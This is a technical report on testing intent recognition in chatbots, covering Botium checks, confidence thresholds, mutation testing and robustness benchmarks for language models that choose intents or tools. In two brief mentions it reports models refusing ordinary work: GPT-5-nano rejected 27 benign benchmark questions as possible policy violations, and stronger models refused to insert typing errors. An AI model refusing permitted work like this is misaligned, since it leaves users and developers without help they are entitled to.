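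Language models make it easy to add mislabelled utterances on a large scale. Suppose a developer asks one for 500 ways to cancel a flight and adds them all under CancelFlight, but one in 20 is a request to change a flight, such as "I can't fly on Tuesday, is there a seat on Thursday?" That makes 25 mislabelled requests. If the chatbot had only 25 real examples of ChangeFlight, half of the change requests in its training data are now labelled CancelFlight. A check of the whole batch would show that 95% of the labels are correct, but not how much the errors affect ChangeFlight. For each pair of neighbouring intents, the developer needs to compare the number of mislabelled utterances with the number of genuine examples of the intent they belong to.

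Sometimes intents overlap, and no label is clearly right. To find these overlaps, Wang and colleagues' toolkit groups intents that the recogniser often confuses with each other. If reviewers can't agree whether "can I get out of Tuesday's flight?" is a cancellation or a change, retraining on more variants won't help. The developer can merge the intents, or have the chatbot ask which one the passenger means.

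*DialogVCS* (2023) describes how defective labels and overlapping intents accumulate from one version of a commercial system to the next. On one widely used platform, over 95% of the bad cases connected with model updates involved intents rather than slots. The paper proposes treating recognition as a task in which an utterance may have several correct intents, only some of which are labelled. A recogniser trained this way doesn't have to learn that the intent "pause the alarm" is wrong just because an older version of the data labelled the same request differently.

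## Testing intent recognition inside a complete chatbot

A chatbot's reply doesn't show which intent the recogniser chose, so a tester who checks only replies can't tell whether intent recognition contributed to a failure. Suppose the retrained AirlineBot answers "I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge" with "Sorry, I can't find that booking". It could give this reply because the recogniser returned ChangeFlight, because the recogniser returned CancelFlight but put Cambridge in the slot for the departure city, because a conversation rule skipped the question about the booking reference, or because the reservation system behind the chatbot was down.

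Developers often build such chatbots on platforms like Google's Dialogflow, Amazon Lex or the open-source Rasa. They define the intents and their training utterances, the *entities* (types of slot value, such as cities or dates), the rules for moving from one step of a conversation to the next, and the actions, which range from sending a fixed reply to calling a booking system. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong reply.

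### A Botium test and its intent check

Botium, a widely used test framework for chatbots, can check the reply and the intent in the same test. Botium's *Testing Conversational AI*, a tutorial, separates the order of the messages from the lists of wordings that can fill each place. A test of cancellations might contain the following:

| Part of the test | Content |
| --- | --- |
| User phrasings | "I need to cancel my flight", "I need to scrap my flight", "Please call off my flight", "I can't take my flight after all" |
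| Accepted replies | "Which flight would you like to cancel?", "Which flight?" |
| Expected intent | CancelFlight |

Botium sends every user phrasing in a separate run, but any one of the listed replies is good enough. The four phrasings therefore give four runs, here with invented results:

| Phrasing | Reply | Intent activated | Where to look for the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cancel my flight" | Which flight would you like to cancel? | CancelFlight | No fault |
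| "scrap my flight" | Where would you like to fly? | BookFlight | Recogniser |
| "call off my flight" | Sorry, something went wrong. | CancelFlight | Slots, rules or backend |
| "can't take my flight" | Which flight? | ChangeFlight | Recogniser |

The last run would have passed without the intent check. AirlineBot asks the same question at the start of a change, so the reply looks fine, and the passenger would discover the mistake a step or two later.

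Botium's *Technical Reference* describes further checks that help with cases like "call off". One requires particular slot values, such as Boston and Cambridge, but doesn't tie them to slots, so it can pass even if the chatbot has swapped the origin and the destination. A stricter check also specifies the slot for each value. Another tests the data behind the reply, such as whether a shopping cart contains the bananas the user ordered. A tester can also query the reservation system directly. If the slots are right and the system is running but never received a cancellation, the fault is probably in the conversation rules or the action.

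The intent check works only where the platform exposes the intent to Botium, as Dialogflow and IBM Watson do. A tester who works through the chat window on the airline's website sees only the reply. Tests through the chat window also run in real time, and the tutorial estimates that a medium-sized chatbot has over 100,000 test utterances. It recommends testing the conversation through the programming interface and running only a small subset of the tests in the browser.

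Longer conversations require many more test runs. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi and Micucci, 2026) notes that Botium tries every combination of phrasings, so three user messages with ten phrasings each produce 1,000 conversations. Longer conversations also give recognition errors more chances to occur. If the recogniser gets 90% of messages right and its errors are independent, a passenger who has to send four messages will have all of them understood 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

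### Confidence thresholds and the fallback reply

So far, this report has treated the top-ranked intent as the recogniser's answer. Many chatbots also require a minimum confidence, or threshold. NiCE's *Intents in Bot Builder*, the documentation of a commercial product, describes the usual rule. The bot uses the intent with the highest confidence above the threshold, and if no intent reaches it, the bot takes a fallback path. A typical fallback reply is "Sorry, I didn't understand that. Could you rephrase?"

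Developers can set the threshold in that product. SentiOne's *Confidence in classification* reports a threshold of 0.4 for another company's engine, partly because two intents rarely both score above 0.4 for the same phrase.

Suppose AirlineBot has a threshold of 0.60 and receives "I have to drop my Cambridge flight". The recogniser gives CancelFlight 0.55, BookFlight 0.25 and ChangeFlight 0.20. A test of the recogniser alone would pass, because CancelFlight ranks first. But 0.55 is below the threshold, so the chatbot sends the passenger the fallback reply instead of handling the cancellation.

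In the complete chatbot, Botium's intent check also fails, because the chatbot activated the fallback intent instead of CancelFlight. A developer would be wrong to conclude that the recogniser can't interpret the verb "drop", although adding examples with "drop" could help by raising the confidence. When a test ends in the fallback, the developer should look at the full ranking before changing the training data.

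Botium, like Oracle's platform, can also fail a test because the confidence is below a set minimum. This minimum is separate from the chatbot's own threshold. If the tester sets it to 80%, a request that AirlineBot recognises with 72% confidence fails the test, even though the chatbot answers it correctly.

### Requests that should get no intent

Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would fix the "drop" request, but it would also make AirlineBot act on more requests that it can't handle. If the chatbot only books, changes and cancels flights, "Can I bring my cat on board?" is *out of scope*, and the right result is no intent, or the fallback intent on platforms that have one. A tester can put such requests in a separate list and accept only fallback replies.

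"What do you charge for cancelling a flight?" is a better out-of-scope test than a request for a pasta recipe, which is easy to reject. The question uses the vocabulary of CancelFlight, but the person hasn't asked to cancel anything. Generators can produce more of these tests, since a paraphrase of an out-of-scope request should also be out of scope. Some variants that a test of the recogniser has to discard are still useful for testing a complete chatbot. For example, "I need to my flight to Cambridge" has no correct intent, but the chatbot should ask the passenger to rephrase it.

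A chatbot that sent everything to the fallback would pass all these tests, so the tester also has to include requests that the chatbot supports. The next table uses invented results for 200 supported requests and 50 out-of-scope ones.

| Threshold | Supported, right intent | Supported, wrong intent | Supported, fallback | Out of scope, fallback | Out of scope, some intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
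| 0.40 | 180 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 164 | 6 | 30 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 130 | 2 | 68 | 47 | 3 |

When the threshold is lowered from 0.60 to 0.40, 24 fewer people with supported requests get the fallback reply. The chatbot identifies the right intent for 16 of them and the wrong one for eight. It also sends 18 more people with out-of-scope requests into a dialogue that can't help them. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on what the chatbot does next. If it asks "Do you want to cancel your flight to Cambridge?", the passenger can correct a wrong guess with one message. But even a few wrong guesses are too many if the chatbot cancels the ticket without asking.

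### Charm's variants and CTG's recorded replies

Botium can generate tests from the chatbot's own files, using the training utterances as user messages and the developer's defined replies as the expected ones. These tests are fairly easy for the recogniser because it has already trained on their wording. Charm, a tool for Dialogflow chatbots, alters the user messages in Botium's tests, for instance by back-translation or synonym replacement. The altered message should lead to the same reply as the original, which applies the same-intent relation to the whole chatbot. An invalid variant wastes more of a developer's time in a whole chatbot, since the developer may search the slots, rules and backend before checking the test message.

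Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025), in *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*, concentrated on the expected replies. Botium and Charm take these from the design files without running the chatbot. Rapisarda and colleagues' Chatbot Test Generator (CTG) holds the conversation and records the replies that come back:

1. Take a Botium test for one intent and look up all the alternative opening messages in the chatbot's files.
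2. Send an opening message and record the reply as the expected one.
3. If the reply asks for a slot value, look up all the values that the chatbot accepts. Otherwise, look up the alternative wordings of the next user message.
4. Continue with the first alternative, and start a new test for each of the others from the same point in the conversation.
5. When there is nothing left to send, undo any side effects, such as appointments in a calendar.

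The difference is clear in tests of a currency converter chatbot. One of Botium's tests opened with "now into Euros", which makes no sense as a first message, and the chatbot rejected it. CTG first sent "Convert 30 Dollars", and the chatbot asked for the target currency. CTG then sent "now into Euros" and recorded the reply that 30 dollars were 27.642 euros. If the chatbot uses live exchange rates, the recorded reply will be out of date as soon as the rate changes.

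Recording has a more basic weakness for intent testing, because it treats the chatbot's current reply as correct. If AirlineBot mistakes "I need to scrap my flight" for a booking request and answers "Where would you like to fly?", a recording tool stores that question as the expected reply. The test then passes while the fault remains and fails once somebody fixes it. CTG takes its wordings from the training data, which the chatbot should rarely misread. Anyone who combined CTG's method with generated variants would also need to check the recognized intent against the seed's label.

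Rapisarda and colleagues compared the three tools on seven Dialogflow chatbots with 3 to 11 intents each. They ran every test 15 times and inspected the failures by hand to find tests that were themselves wrong.

| | Botium | Charm | CTG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Correct tests, all chatbots pooled | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| Correct tests, mean of the seven chatbots | 74% | 83% | 88% |
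| Intents covered | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| Entity values covered | 26% | 26% | 47% |

The tools' scores are closer together in the third row, which is calculated from the results for each chatbot, than in the second, which pools the results. Two chatbots, for a shop and a hotel, account for 79% of CTG's tests, and CTG did very well on both. On the weather and appointment chatbots, only 60% and 57% of its tests were correct, a lower share than for either competitor. The measure also favours a tool that records replies, because a test that has stored a wrong reply passes every time and counts as correct.

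Some tests were wrong because they skipped a necessary earlier step. Others were wrong because a previous test had left data behind, such as an appointment in the slot that the next test needed. CTG's design avoids both problems. None of the tools could handle a chatbot that has several ways to say the same thing. For example, a test that expected a greeting starting with "Hi" failed whenever the hotel chatbot opened with "Good day".

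The intents that all three tools missed were often fallback intents. Training utterances are examples of requests the chatbot should understand, so a tool that builds tests from them rarely sends anything the chatbot should reject. For now, testers mostly have to write out-of-scope tests themselves.

### Planting faults in the chatbot

Coverage shows that a test reached an intent, but not that the test would notice if something were wrong there. *Mutation testing* measures this by planting faults. A program makes many copies of the chatbot, each with one deliberate fault, such as a deleted intent or a missing step in a conversation. These copies are the *mutants*. If a test that passes on the original fails on a mutant, it has detected, or "killed", that mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and others are too broken to run, so neither kind counts:

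mutation score = killed / (generated − broken − equivalent)

In the seven-chatbot comparison, CTG's tests killed 55 of 97 mutants (57%), Botium's killed 46 (47%) and Charm's killed 44 (45%). CTG had the highest score on four chatbots and tied with the others on one other. Charm scored almost as high as Botium with one-fifth as many tests.

In *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on three Rasa chatbots, using only tests generated by Botium. They planted faults with MutaBot, a tool the group first built for Dialogflow.

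| Chatbot | Intents | Tests | Faults in the structure, killed | Faults in the flow, killed | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock Paper Scissors | 6 | 46 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 13 | 48% |
| PJs Chatbot (food orders) | 7 | 74 | 20 of 23 | 7 of 12 | 77% |
| Customer Service | 20 | 83 | 23 of 37 | 8 of 35 | 43% |

Most structural faults are deletions, such as the removal of an intent or an entity. Across the three chatbots, the tests detected 68% of structural faults but only 35% of faults in the conversation flow. Deleted intents were the easiest to detect, because a request for a missing intent activates a different one, so Botium's intent check fails.

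The same check explains some of the misses. In one Rock Paper Scissors mutant, the chatbot could no longer store the player's choice. When the user sent "Paper", it replied "You chose None", and the test passed because the intent was right. In a PJs mutant, the chatbot no longer asked for an address after the customer chose home delivery. No test continued past the choice of home delivery, so the tests missed this fault.

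Three chatbots are a small sample, but earlier results were no better. Clerissi and colleagues report that Botium had detected at most 37% of the planted faults in their Dialogflow experiments. They also cite an average of 46% on Rasa chatbots from *Mutation Testing for Task-Oriented Chatbots* (2024), in which a separate group introduced its own set of faults.

None of these scores measures how well a test suite finds wording that is unfamiliar to the chatbot. Deleting CancelFlight is a much cruder fault than failing to understand "scrap". A more relevant mutant would be a copy of AirlineBot trained without any utterance containing "call off". A suite whose cancellations all use the verb "cancel" would probably miss this mutant, while one with Charm's synonyms might catch it.

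### Single exchanges and weak checks

In February 2026, Clerissi and Micucci, who work in the same group, built on these findings to criticise current tools more broadly. They argue that the tools mostly test a single request and its reply, and that their checks do little more than compare the chatbot with its own earlier behaviour, allowing almost no rewording. They add that researchers have mostly evaluated the tools on a few chatbots, some of them outdated or toy examples.

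The complaint about single exchanges applies more to Botium than to CTG, which builds conversations step by step. The complaint about checks applies to both. The intent check is too lenient because it accepts "You chose None", and the text check is too strict because it rejects "Good day".

Their paper is a plan for a study to test this criticism. The study would cover 45 chatbots (15 each from Rasa, Dialogflow and Amazon Lex), which is three times as many as the largest earlier study of this kind. From a list of 15 tools, Clerissi and Micucci chose five that are freely available and test whole conversations. This excludes DialTest, which tests only the recogniser. BotSIM, the Salesforce toolkit by Wang and colleagues, isn't among the 15.

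Three of the five are Botium, Charm and CTG. Asymob TCG generates Botium tests to reach coverage targets. Tracer, presented at the software testing conference ICTSS (2025), starts from conversations with the chatbot rather than from training utterances. According to PyPI's *TRACER* page, a large language model holds several of these conversations to work out the chatbot's functions and limitations. Tracer then writes user profiles, which a simulated user can follow in the tests.

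The study will measure how many generated tests are usable, how much of the conversation and the backend they reach, and how often the same test gives different results across five runs. To judge the checks, the researchers will run the tests on the original chatbots and on mutants, then decide by hand whether each pass or failure was justified. This would give a detection rate and also a false alarm rate, which the mutation scores above lack.

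The results don't appear to be out as of October 2026. Some of the researchers also developed CTG, but they have published their hypothesis and methods in advance, which makes it harder for them to favour their own tool. Charm and CTG work only with Dialogflow and Tracer only with Rasa, so the study can't show whether, in the same chatbot, Tracer's simulated users find more faults than CTG's recorded conversations.

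## Testing large language models that recognise intents

Many newer chatbots use a prompted general-purpose language model, rather than a recogniser trained for the purpose, to identify what the user wants from each utterance. The developer can change such a recogniser in minutes by editing the prompt, but it's harder to test because it may give different answers to the same utterance.

### Choosing an intent or choosing a tool

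In the simpler arrangement, the model is used like a classifier. The developer lists the intents in the prompt with a short description of each, such as "CancelFlight: the passenger wants to give up a booked flight", and tells the model to reply with one name from the list, or with "None" if nothing fits. The prompt can also include a few labelled utterances as examples.

Other systems give the model a list of *tools* instead of asking it to name an intent. Tools are programs the model can run, each with a name, a description and parameters. If a passenger types "I need to scrap my flight to Cambridge", the model should call a tool such as cancel_flight with Cambridge as the destination. The tool corresponds to the intent and its parameters to the slots, so a tester can read the recognised intent from the log of calls.

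Generating variants and checking their validity work as before, because a paraphrase of a cancellation is still a cancellation. The differences start when the tester runs the recogniser:

| | Trained classifier | Prompted choice of intent | Choice of tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible output | One of the intents | Any text, including unlisted names and refusals | One call, several calls, a question or plain text |
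| Probabilities | Usually one per intent | Often unavailable | Often unavailable |
| Same answer on every run | Normally | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| What the developer can edit | Training data | Instructions, intent descriptions, examples | Instructions, tool names and descriptions |

The scoring program needs rules for answers that aren't on the list, such as refusals, which are neither the right intent nor a wrong one. In *MORTAR*'s tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano refused 27 questions as possible violations of its usage policy, although the larger GPT-5 answered the same questions.

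The first tool an assistant calls may also differ from the one that carries out the request. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes a dialogue in which a user wants to modify an alarm and the assistant has to authenticate the user first. Calling GetUserToken would therefore be correct, but a tester who compares only the first call with the tool for modifying alarms would record a false failure.

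### Repeating the seed

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable token, which removes most of the variation, though the output of hosted models can still vary a little. Testers can't freely set the temperature of some reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues note this about GPT-5.4, which they used as a judge.

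Suppose a model returns CancelFlight for "I need to cancel my flight" in 90% of runs, and paraphrasing the sentence doesn't change that rate. If a tester runs the original and a paraphrase once each, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the original passes and the paraphrase fails. In about 90 of 1,000 such pairs, the new wording would appear to have caused a failure.

The tester therefore has to run both the seed and the variant several times. If the seed gets the right intent in nine runs out of ten and the variant in four, the change in wording probably caused the drop. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would still occur about 6% of the time. That is good enough to decide which variant to investigate first, but a tester who compares hundreds of variants should retest the suspicious ones with fresh runs.

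A failure that occurs in only some runs is still a real failure. If a chatbot misreads "scrap my flight" in four runs out of ten, it will misread it for roughly four in ten passengers who type it.

Repeated runs can also replace missing probabilities. In a constructed example, a model labels "I have to drop my Cambridge flight" as CancelFlight in seven runs out of ten, BookFlight in two and ChangeFlight in one. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the Gini impurity is

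1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46

A guided search can use this figure as usual, but it is a rough estimate. With ten runs, the estimate averages only nine-tenths of the true impurity. It can also miss rare answers completely, because a model that returns the wrong intent in 10% of runs has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting all ten right. At ten runs per variant, a search that would need 60 runs with a classifier needs 600 with a language model. It makes sense to run each variant a few times at first, then add runs for those whose labels disagree.

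### Separating intent, wording and chance

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, by Kunievsky and Evans, sets two conditions for a model that understands intent. Prompts with the same intent should produce the same distribution of answers, and prompts with different intents should produce different distributions.

To measure how close a model comes, Kunievsky and Evans repeat every prompt and divide the variation in the answers into three shares that add up to 1:

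intent share + wording share + remaining share = 1

The intent share is the variation between average answers to different intents. The wording share is the variation between average answers to different phrasings of one intent. The rest is variation between repeated runs of one prompt, whether from random sampling or from a question with no single right answer.

Their experiments used questions about areas such as travel, personal finance and health that call for a numerical estimate. They changed the intent by changing a value in the question, such as a person's income in a question about tax. In a chatbot, this would be a change of slot value, so the study doesn't measure whether a model can tell a cancellation from a booking. To vary the wording, they translated each question through a chain of languages and back into English, filtered the results with GPT-4.1, and had people check that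 the meaning had largely survived. Each question template had 12 intents and ten paraphrases, with 25 answers to every prompt. Five models from the Llama and Gemma families gave almost 1.8 million answers in total.

Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models (Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters) and about half in the three larger ones. Yet the larger models were also more sensitive to wording. A small model may seem less affected by paraphrasing because its answers are so noisy that neither intent nor wording explains much of them. For this reason Kunievsky and Evans combine two measures into an index:

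purity = intent share / (intent share + wording share)

index = 2 × purity × intent share / (purity + intent share)

In an invented example, intent has a share of 0.20, wording 0.05 and the rest 0.75, which gives a purity of 0.80 and an index of 0.32. Changing the shares to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 lowers purity to 0.71 but raises the index to 0.59.

For categories such as intent labels, the study replaces variance with *entropy*, another measure of how mixed the answers are. Suppose a tester runs two phrasings of a cancellation and two of a booking, equally often, on two recognisers. Both label every booking correctly. The first always labels "cancel" correctly but always labels "scrap" as BookFlight. The second returns CancelFlight in half the runs for each verb and BookFlight in the other half.

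| | Labelled correctly | Due to intent | Due to wording | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First recogniser | 75% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Second recogniser | 75% | 38% | 0% | 62% |

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two, but they need different repairs. The first is missing some vocabulary, which a better description or an example might supply. The second is unreliable even on the plainest wording, so adding synonyms to its prompt won't solve the problem.

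None of these shares measures correctness. A recogniser that always swapped CancelFlight and BookFlight would have a perfect intent share, so the tester still needs the seeds' labels.

### Tool choice in AgentRobustBench

Zhou and colleagues collected 199 requests from five earlier benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways to produce 3,522 variants. They tested 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025. An answer counted as correct only if both the tool and its parameters were right, so the scores cover slots as well as intents. The models scored between 52% and 78% on the original requests.

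Only two of the 22 changes affect how the user words the request. The others alter the list of tools, the information about their cost and speed, or the reply when the model calls a tool. The last column below averages the published drops over all 21 models:

| Where the change is | Kind of change | Average drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request | Typing errors | 7.7 |
| The request | Paraphrase | 2.1 |
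| Descriptions | Reworded tool descriptions | 0.3 |
| Descriptions | Reworded parameter descriptions | 0.7 |
| List of tools | Second tool with the same name (five kinds) | 15–19 |
| List of tools | Related tools with other purposes | 8.5 |
| Cost and speed | Rival tool with a name that suggests it is cheap or fast (two kinds) | 35–37 |
| Cost and speed | Rival tool with a neutral name (two kinds) | 25–26 |
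| Cost and speed | Abbreviated name for the right tool (two kinds) | 54–57 |
| Reply to the call | Timeout or malformed reply | 14–15 |
| Reply to the call | Server error or changed format | 23–30 |
| Reply to the call | Too many requests or failed authorisation | 43–49 |

Zhou and colleagues summarise the first four rows as an average drop of less than 5% for every model. Typing errors caused a larger drop than that, but rewording the descriptions had almost no effect and so lowered the average. Some of the loss from typing errors also has little to do with intent, since a model can choose the right tool but copy a misspelled name into a parameter.

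The small drop for paraphrases is encouraging, but many of these choices are easy. Requests came with an average of about three to eight tools, depending on their source, and the tools could be very different. For example, a request about a gene mutation came with one tool for looking up mutations and another for listing collectable items in a video game. CancelFlight and ChangeFlight are much easier to confuse. On paraphrases, o4-mini's score fell from 70.9% to 62.3%, the largest drop of any model, although the margin of error for a single model is about nine points either way. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), an earlier test that Zhou and colleagues cite, found losses of 13–19% after researchers reworded requests or modified the set of tools. Many of those errors were wrong parameter values.

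The largest drops in the table need a more cautious reading. In the published example of an abbreviated name, the right tool becomes "mut_type.find" while "mutation_type.find" stays on the list. The request doesn't mention cost or speed, so unless the tool descriptions rule out the old name, a model that picks it has hardly misunderstood the user. All 21 models scored below 22% on both kinds of abbreviation, so the test itself may be at fault. These two kinds also explain most of o4-mini's average drop of 33 points on cost and speed, since it lost only 10 to 16 points on the other four kinds.

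The accuracy drops for cost and speed also come from comparing different sets of requests. The percentages imply 102 variants for four of these kinds and 144 for the other two, but Zhou and colleagues subtract each score from the accuracy on all 199 originals. Part of the drop could therefore come from the selection of requests.

The last three rows measure how the model responds to an error message, not whether it recognises an intent. The model has already called a tool, and it passes if it makes the right call after the error. Trying again after a timeout is sensible, but it's less obvious that a model should repeat a call after a message that its credentials are invalid.

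Larger models weren't reliably more robust. LoopTool-32B lost 51 points on cost and speed, and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 43. But the larger model started from a higher score, and the two ended up almost level, at about 27% and 28%.

### The audit of the variants

GPT-5-mini wrote most of the paraphrases. For typing errors, Zhou and colleagues used the older GPT-4o mini, because stronger models tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to add them. GPT-5.4 then rated 50 randomly sampled pairs for each of four kinds of change, from 1 (the intent is broken) to 5 (identical). Four pairs in one group had no text to compare, which left 196.

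| Kind of change | Pairs | Average score | Pairs scored 1 or 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors | 50 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Paraphrased requests | 50 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Reworded tool descriptions | 50 | 4.98 | 0 |
| Reworded parameter descriptions | 46 | 4.72 | 0 |

These scores are high, but even if a sample of 50 paraphrases contains no bad ones, up to about 6% of all the paraphrases could still be bad. The average drop on paraphrases was only 2.1 points, and all 21 models received the same paraphrases, so a few bad ones could account for the whole drop. Checking larger samples, or having people read the paraphrases that most models failed, would help to settle this.

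The only pair of requests that scored 3 had typos in a patient's and a doctor's name ("Jonh" and "Smmith"), although the prompt had forbidden changes to proper nouns. The audit also left out the other 18 kinds of change, including the abbreviated names.

### Training on altered requests

Zhou and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on altered data. They used a public training method for tool use and replaced its training requests with about 4,000 altered ones. During training, the model produced four answers to each request, and the program rewarded those with the right format, tool and parameters. The training data covered 16 kinds of change but none of the error messages. In a second version, about half the requests were unaltered.

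| | Trained on original requests | All requests altered | Half altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on original requests | 63.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy on all variants | 40.4% | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| Accuracy with typing errors | 56.3% | 60.3% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on paraphrased requests | 64.3% | 65.3% | 62.3% |
| Drop on cost and speed | 45.0 points | 33.1 points | 36.4 points |
| Drop after error messages | 31.5 points | 23.1 points | 23.2 points |

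The overall gain is clear, but little of it comes from better handling of reworded requests. On paraphrases, the model trained on fully altered data gained one point, or two requests out of 199. The model trained without altered data had lost nothing on paraphrases, so there was little to fix.

The improvement after error messages is more surprising, since the model had never trained on them. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to persistence. The model made no further call in 47% of its failures before training on altered requests, and in 34% afterwards.

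Accuracy on variants that changed cost and speed improved less when the training data covered only other kinds of change. It rose from 18.8% to 23.0% with training on changes to requests, descriptions and the list of tools, and to 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included cost and speed. Similarly, most of the gain in LAUG's results came from training on the same kind of change as in the test.

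### When earlier messages change the meaning

Language models often receive the whole conversation, and the earlier messages can determine the intent of the latest one. "Make it Thursday instead" is part of BookFlight if the passenger is still choosing a flight, but it means ChangeFlight if the chatbot has just confirmed a booking. Changing the earlier messages can therefore change the correct intent even when the latest message stays the same.

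*MORTAR* tests question answering over several turns, using 500 dialogues in which people asked questions about a short text. Guo, Aleti and colleagues, who developed it, alter each dialogue and then work out what should happen to the answers:

1. Shuffle the questions, remove some, repeat some, or combine these changes. By default, the program removes or repeats 30% of them.
2. Have a language model rewrite each question so that it makes sense alone, once with the original context and once with the altered one. For example, "How old is he?" may become "How old is Alex?" in one and "How old is Bob?" in the other.
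3. Compare the two rewritten questions, and the reference answers to them, using sentence vectors. If the average similarity is at least 0.8, treat the meaning as unchanged.
4. Require a similar answer if the meaning is unchanged and a different answer if it has changed.

Testing intent recognition would require changing the last step, because a change in meaning doesn't always change the intent. For example, "Cancel his flight" is a cancellation whether "his" refers to Alex or Bob. A person or another model would have to label the rewritten utterance's intent.

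The step-by-step check on meaning was right for 92% of 141 questions that people had labelled. It recognised 76% of the questions whose meaning had changed, while the same language model recognised only 4% when the researchers asked it for a direct verdict. Over 20 repeats, about 84% of the step-by-step judgements matched those of the first run, so the checker's results vary between runs, as do those of the system it checks.

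Guo and colleagues tested eight models. GPT-5 answered 5.8% of the original questions wrongly, and 20.7% of the checks on altered dialogues reported a violation. People inspected 120 reported violations from *MORTAR* and judged 76% genuine, compared with 61% for the best method that altered single questions.

In 43% of GPT-5's violations, the model gave the original answer although the program had marked the question's meaning as changed. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because the model still had the text. If the text mentions only one man, "How old is he?" is clear without the earlier questions. The program's check was also wrong for roughly a fifth of the questions it marked as changed.

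### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

Developers who use a hosted language model often can't retrain it, or have too few examples to make retraining worthwhile, so they usually start by editing the descriptions of the intents or tools. Zhou and colleagues list two faults from real software that developers fixed this way. In LlamaIndex, a framework for building assistants, a request to summarise a document went to a search tool until developers edited the tool descriptions. In a database product, models kept choosing the wrong one of nine similar tools, and the developers added clauses about when not to use each tool. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy before and after these repairs, so it's unclear how much such edits usually improve accuracy.

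For an airline, a clause of this kind might be "Do not use CancelFlight if the passenger wants to travel on another date or is only asking about fees." It is more useful than a polished version of the old description because it distinguishes two intents. Rewording the descriptions barely affected scores in *AgentRobustBench*, perhaps because the paraphrases kept the same information and the tools often had little in common. Wording matters far more when several tools could plausibly do the job. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Faghih and colleagues in which editing a tool's description changed how often models used it by up to a factor of ten.

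Labelled examples in the prompt can teach the model conventions that a description leaves out, such as treating "I can't make my flight" as a cancellation at this airline. However, an example that could fit two intents can also cause the model to misclassify similar requests. If the prompt labels "I can't fly on Tuesday" as CancelFlight, the model may start to cancel flights for people who want to travel on Wednesday instead.

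If the earlier conversation causes the errors, the developer can have a model rewrite each message so that it makes sense on its own before another prompt chooses the intent, as *MORTAR* does in its check. "Make it Thursday instead" would become "Change my confirmed Cambridge flight to Thursday". This adds a model call for every message, and a mistake in the rewriting leads to the wrong intent.

More reasoning can also reduce violations. When Guo and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5-nano from low to high, violations fell by 13%, from 16,409 to 14,316. But the model produced about eight times as many output tokens, which is a large increase for a small improvement in a customer service chatbot that has to reply quickly.

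Another option is to run the recogniser several times and take the most common answer. This makes its answers more consistent, but if it usually misunderstands an input in the same way, voting makes that error more likely. If there is only one likely wrong answer and each run is right 90% of the time, a majority of five runs is right 99% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

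Editing a prompt needs the same precautions as retraining. If a developer adds verbs to the description of CancelFlight, for instance, they must test the edit with other verbs. The test must also cover every intent, because all the intents share one prompt. Suppose that, with 50 variants for each intent, an edit raises the number of correctly recognised cancellation requests from 40 to 47 but lowers the number of correctly recognised change requests from 46 to 39. The total is still 86, but the model now misrecognises seven more change requests, and the system may cancel the tickets of users who wanted another date.

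The tester should run the old and new prompts several times on the same variants, since a difference of two or three answers may be due to chance. Results can also change when the provider replaces a hosted model, even if the developer has edited nothing. Developers should therefore record which version of the model they tested and rerun the regression suite before moving to another.
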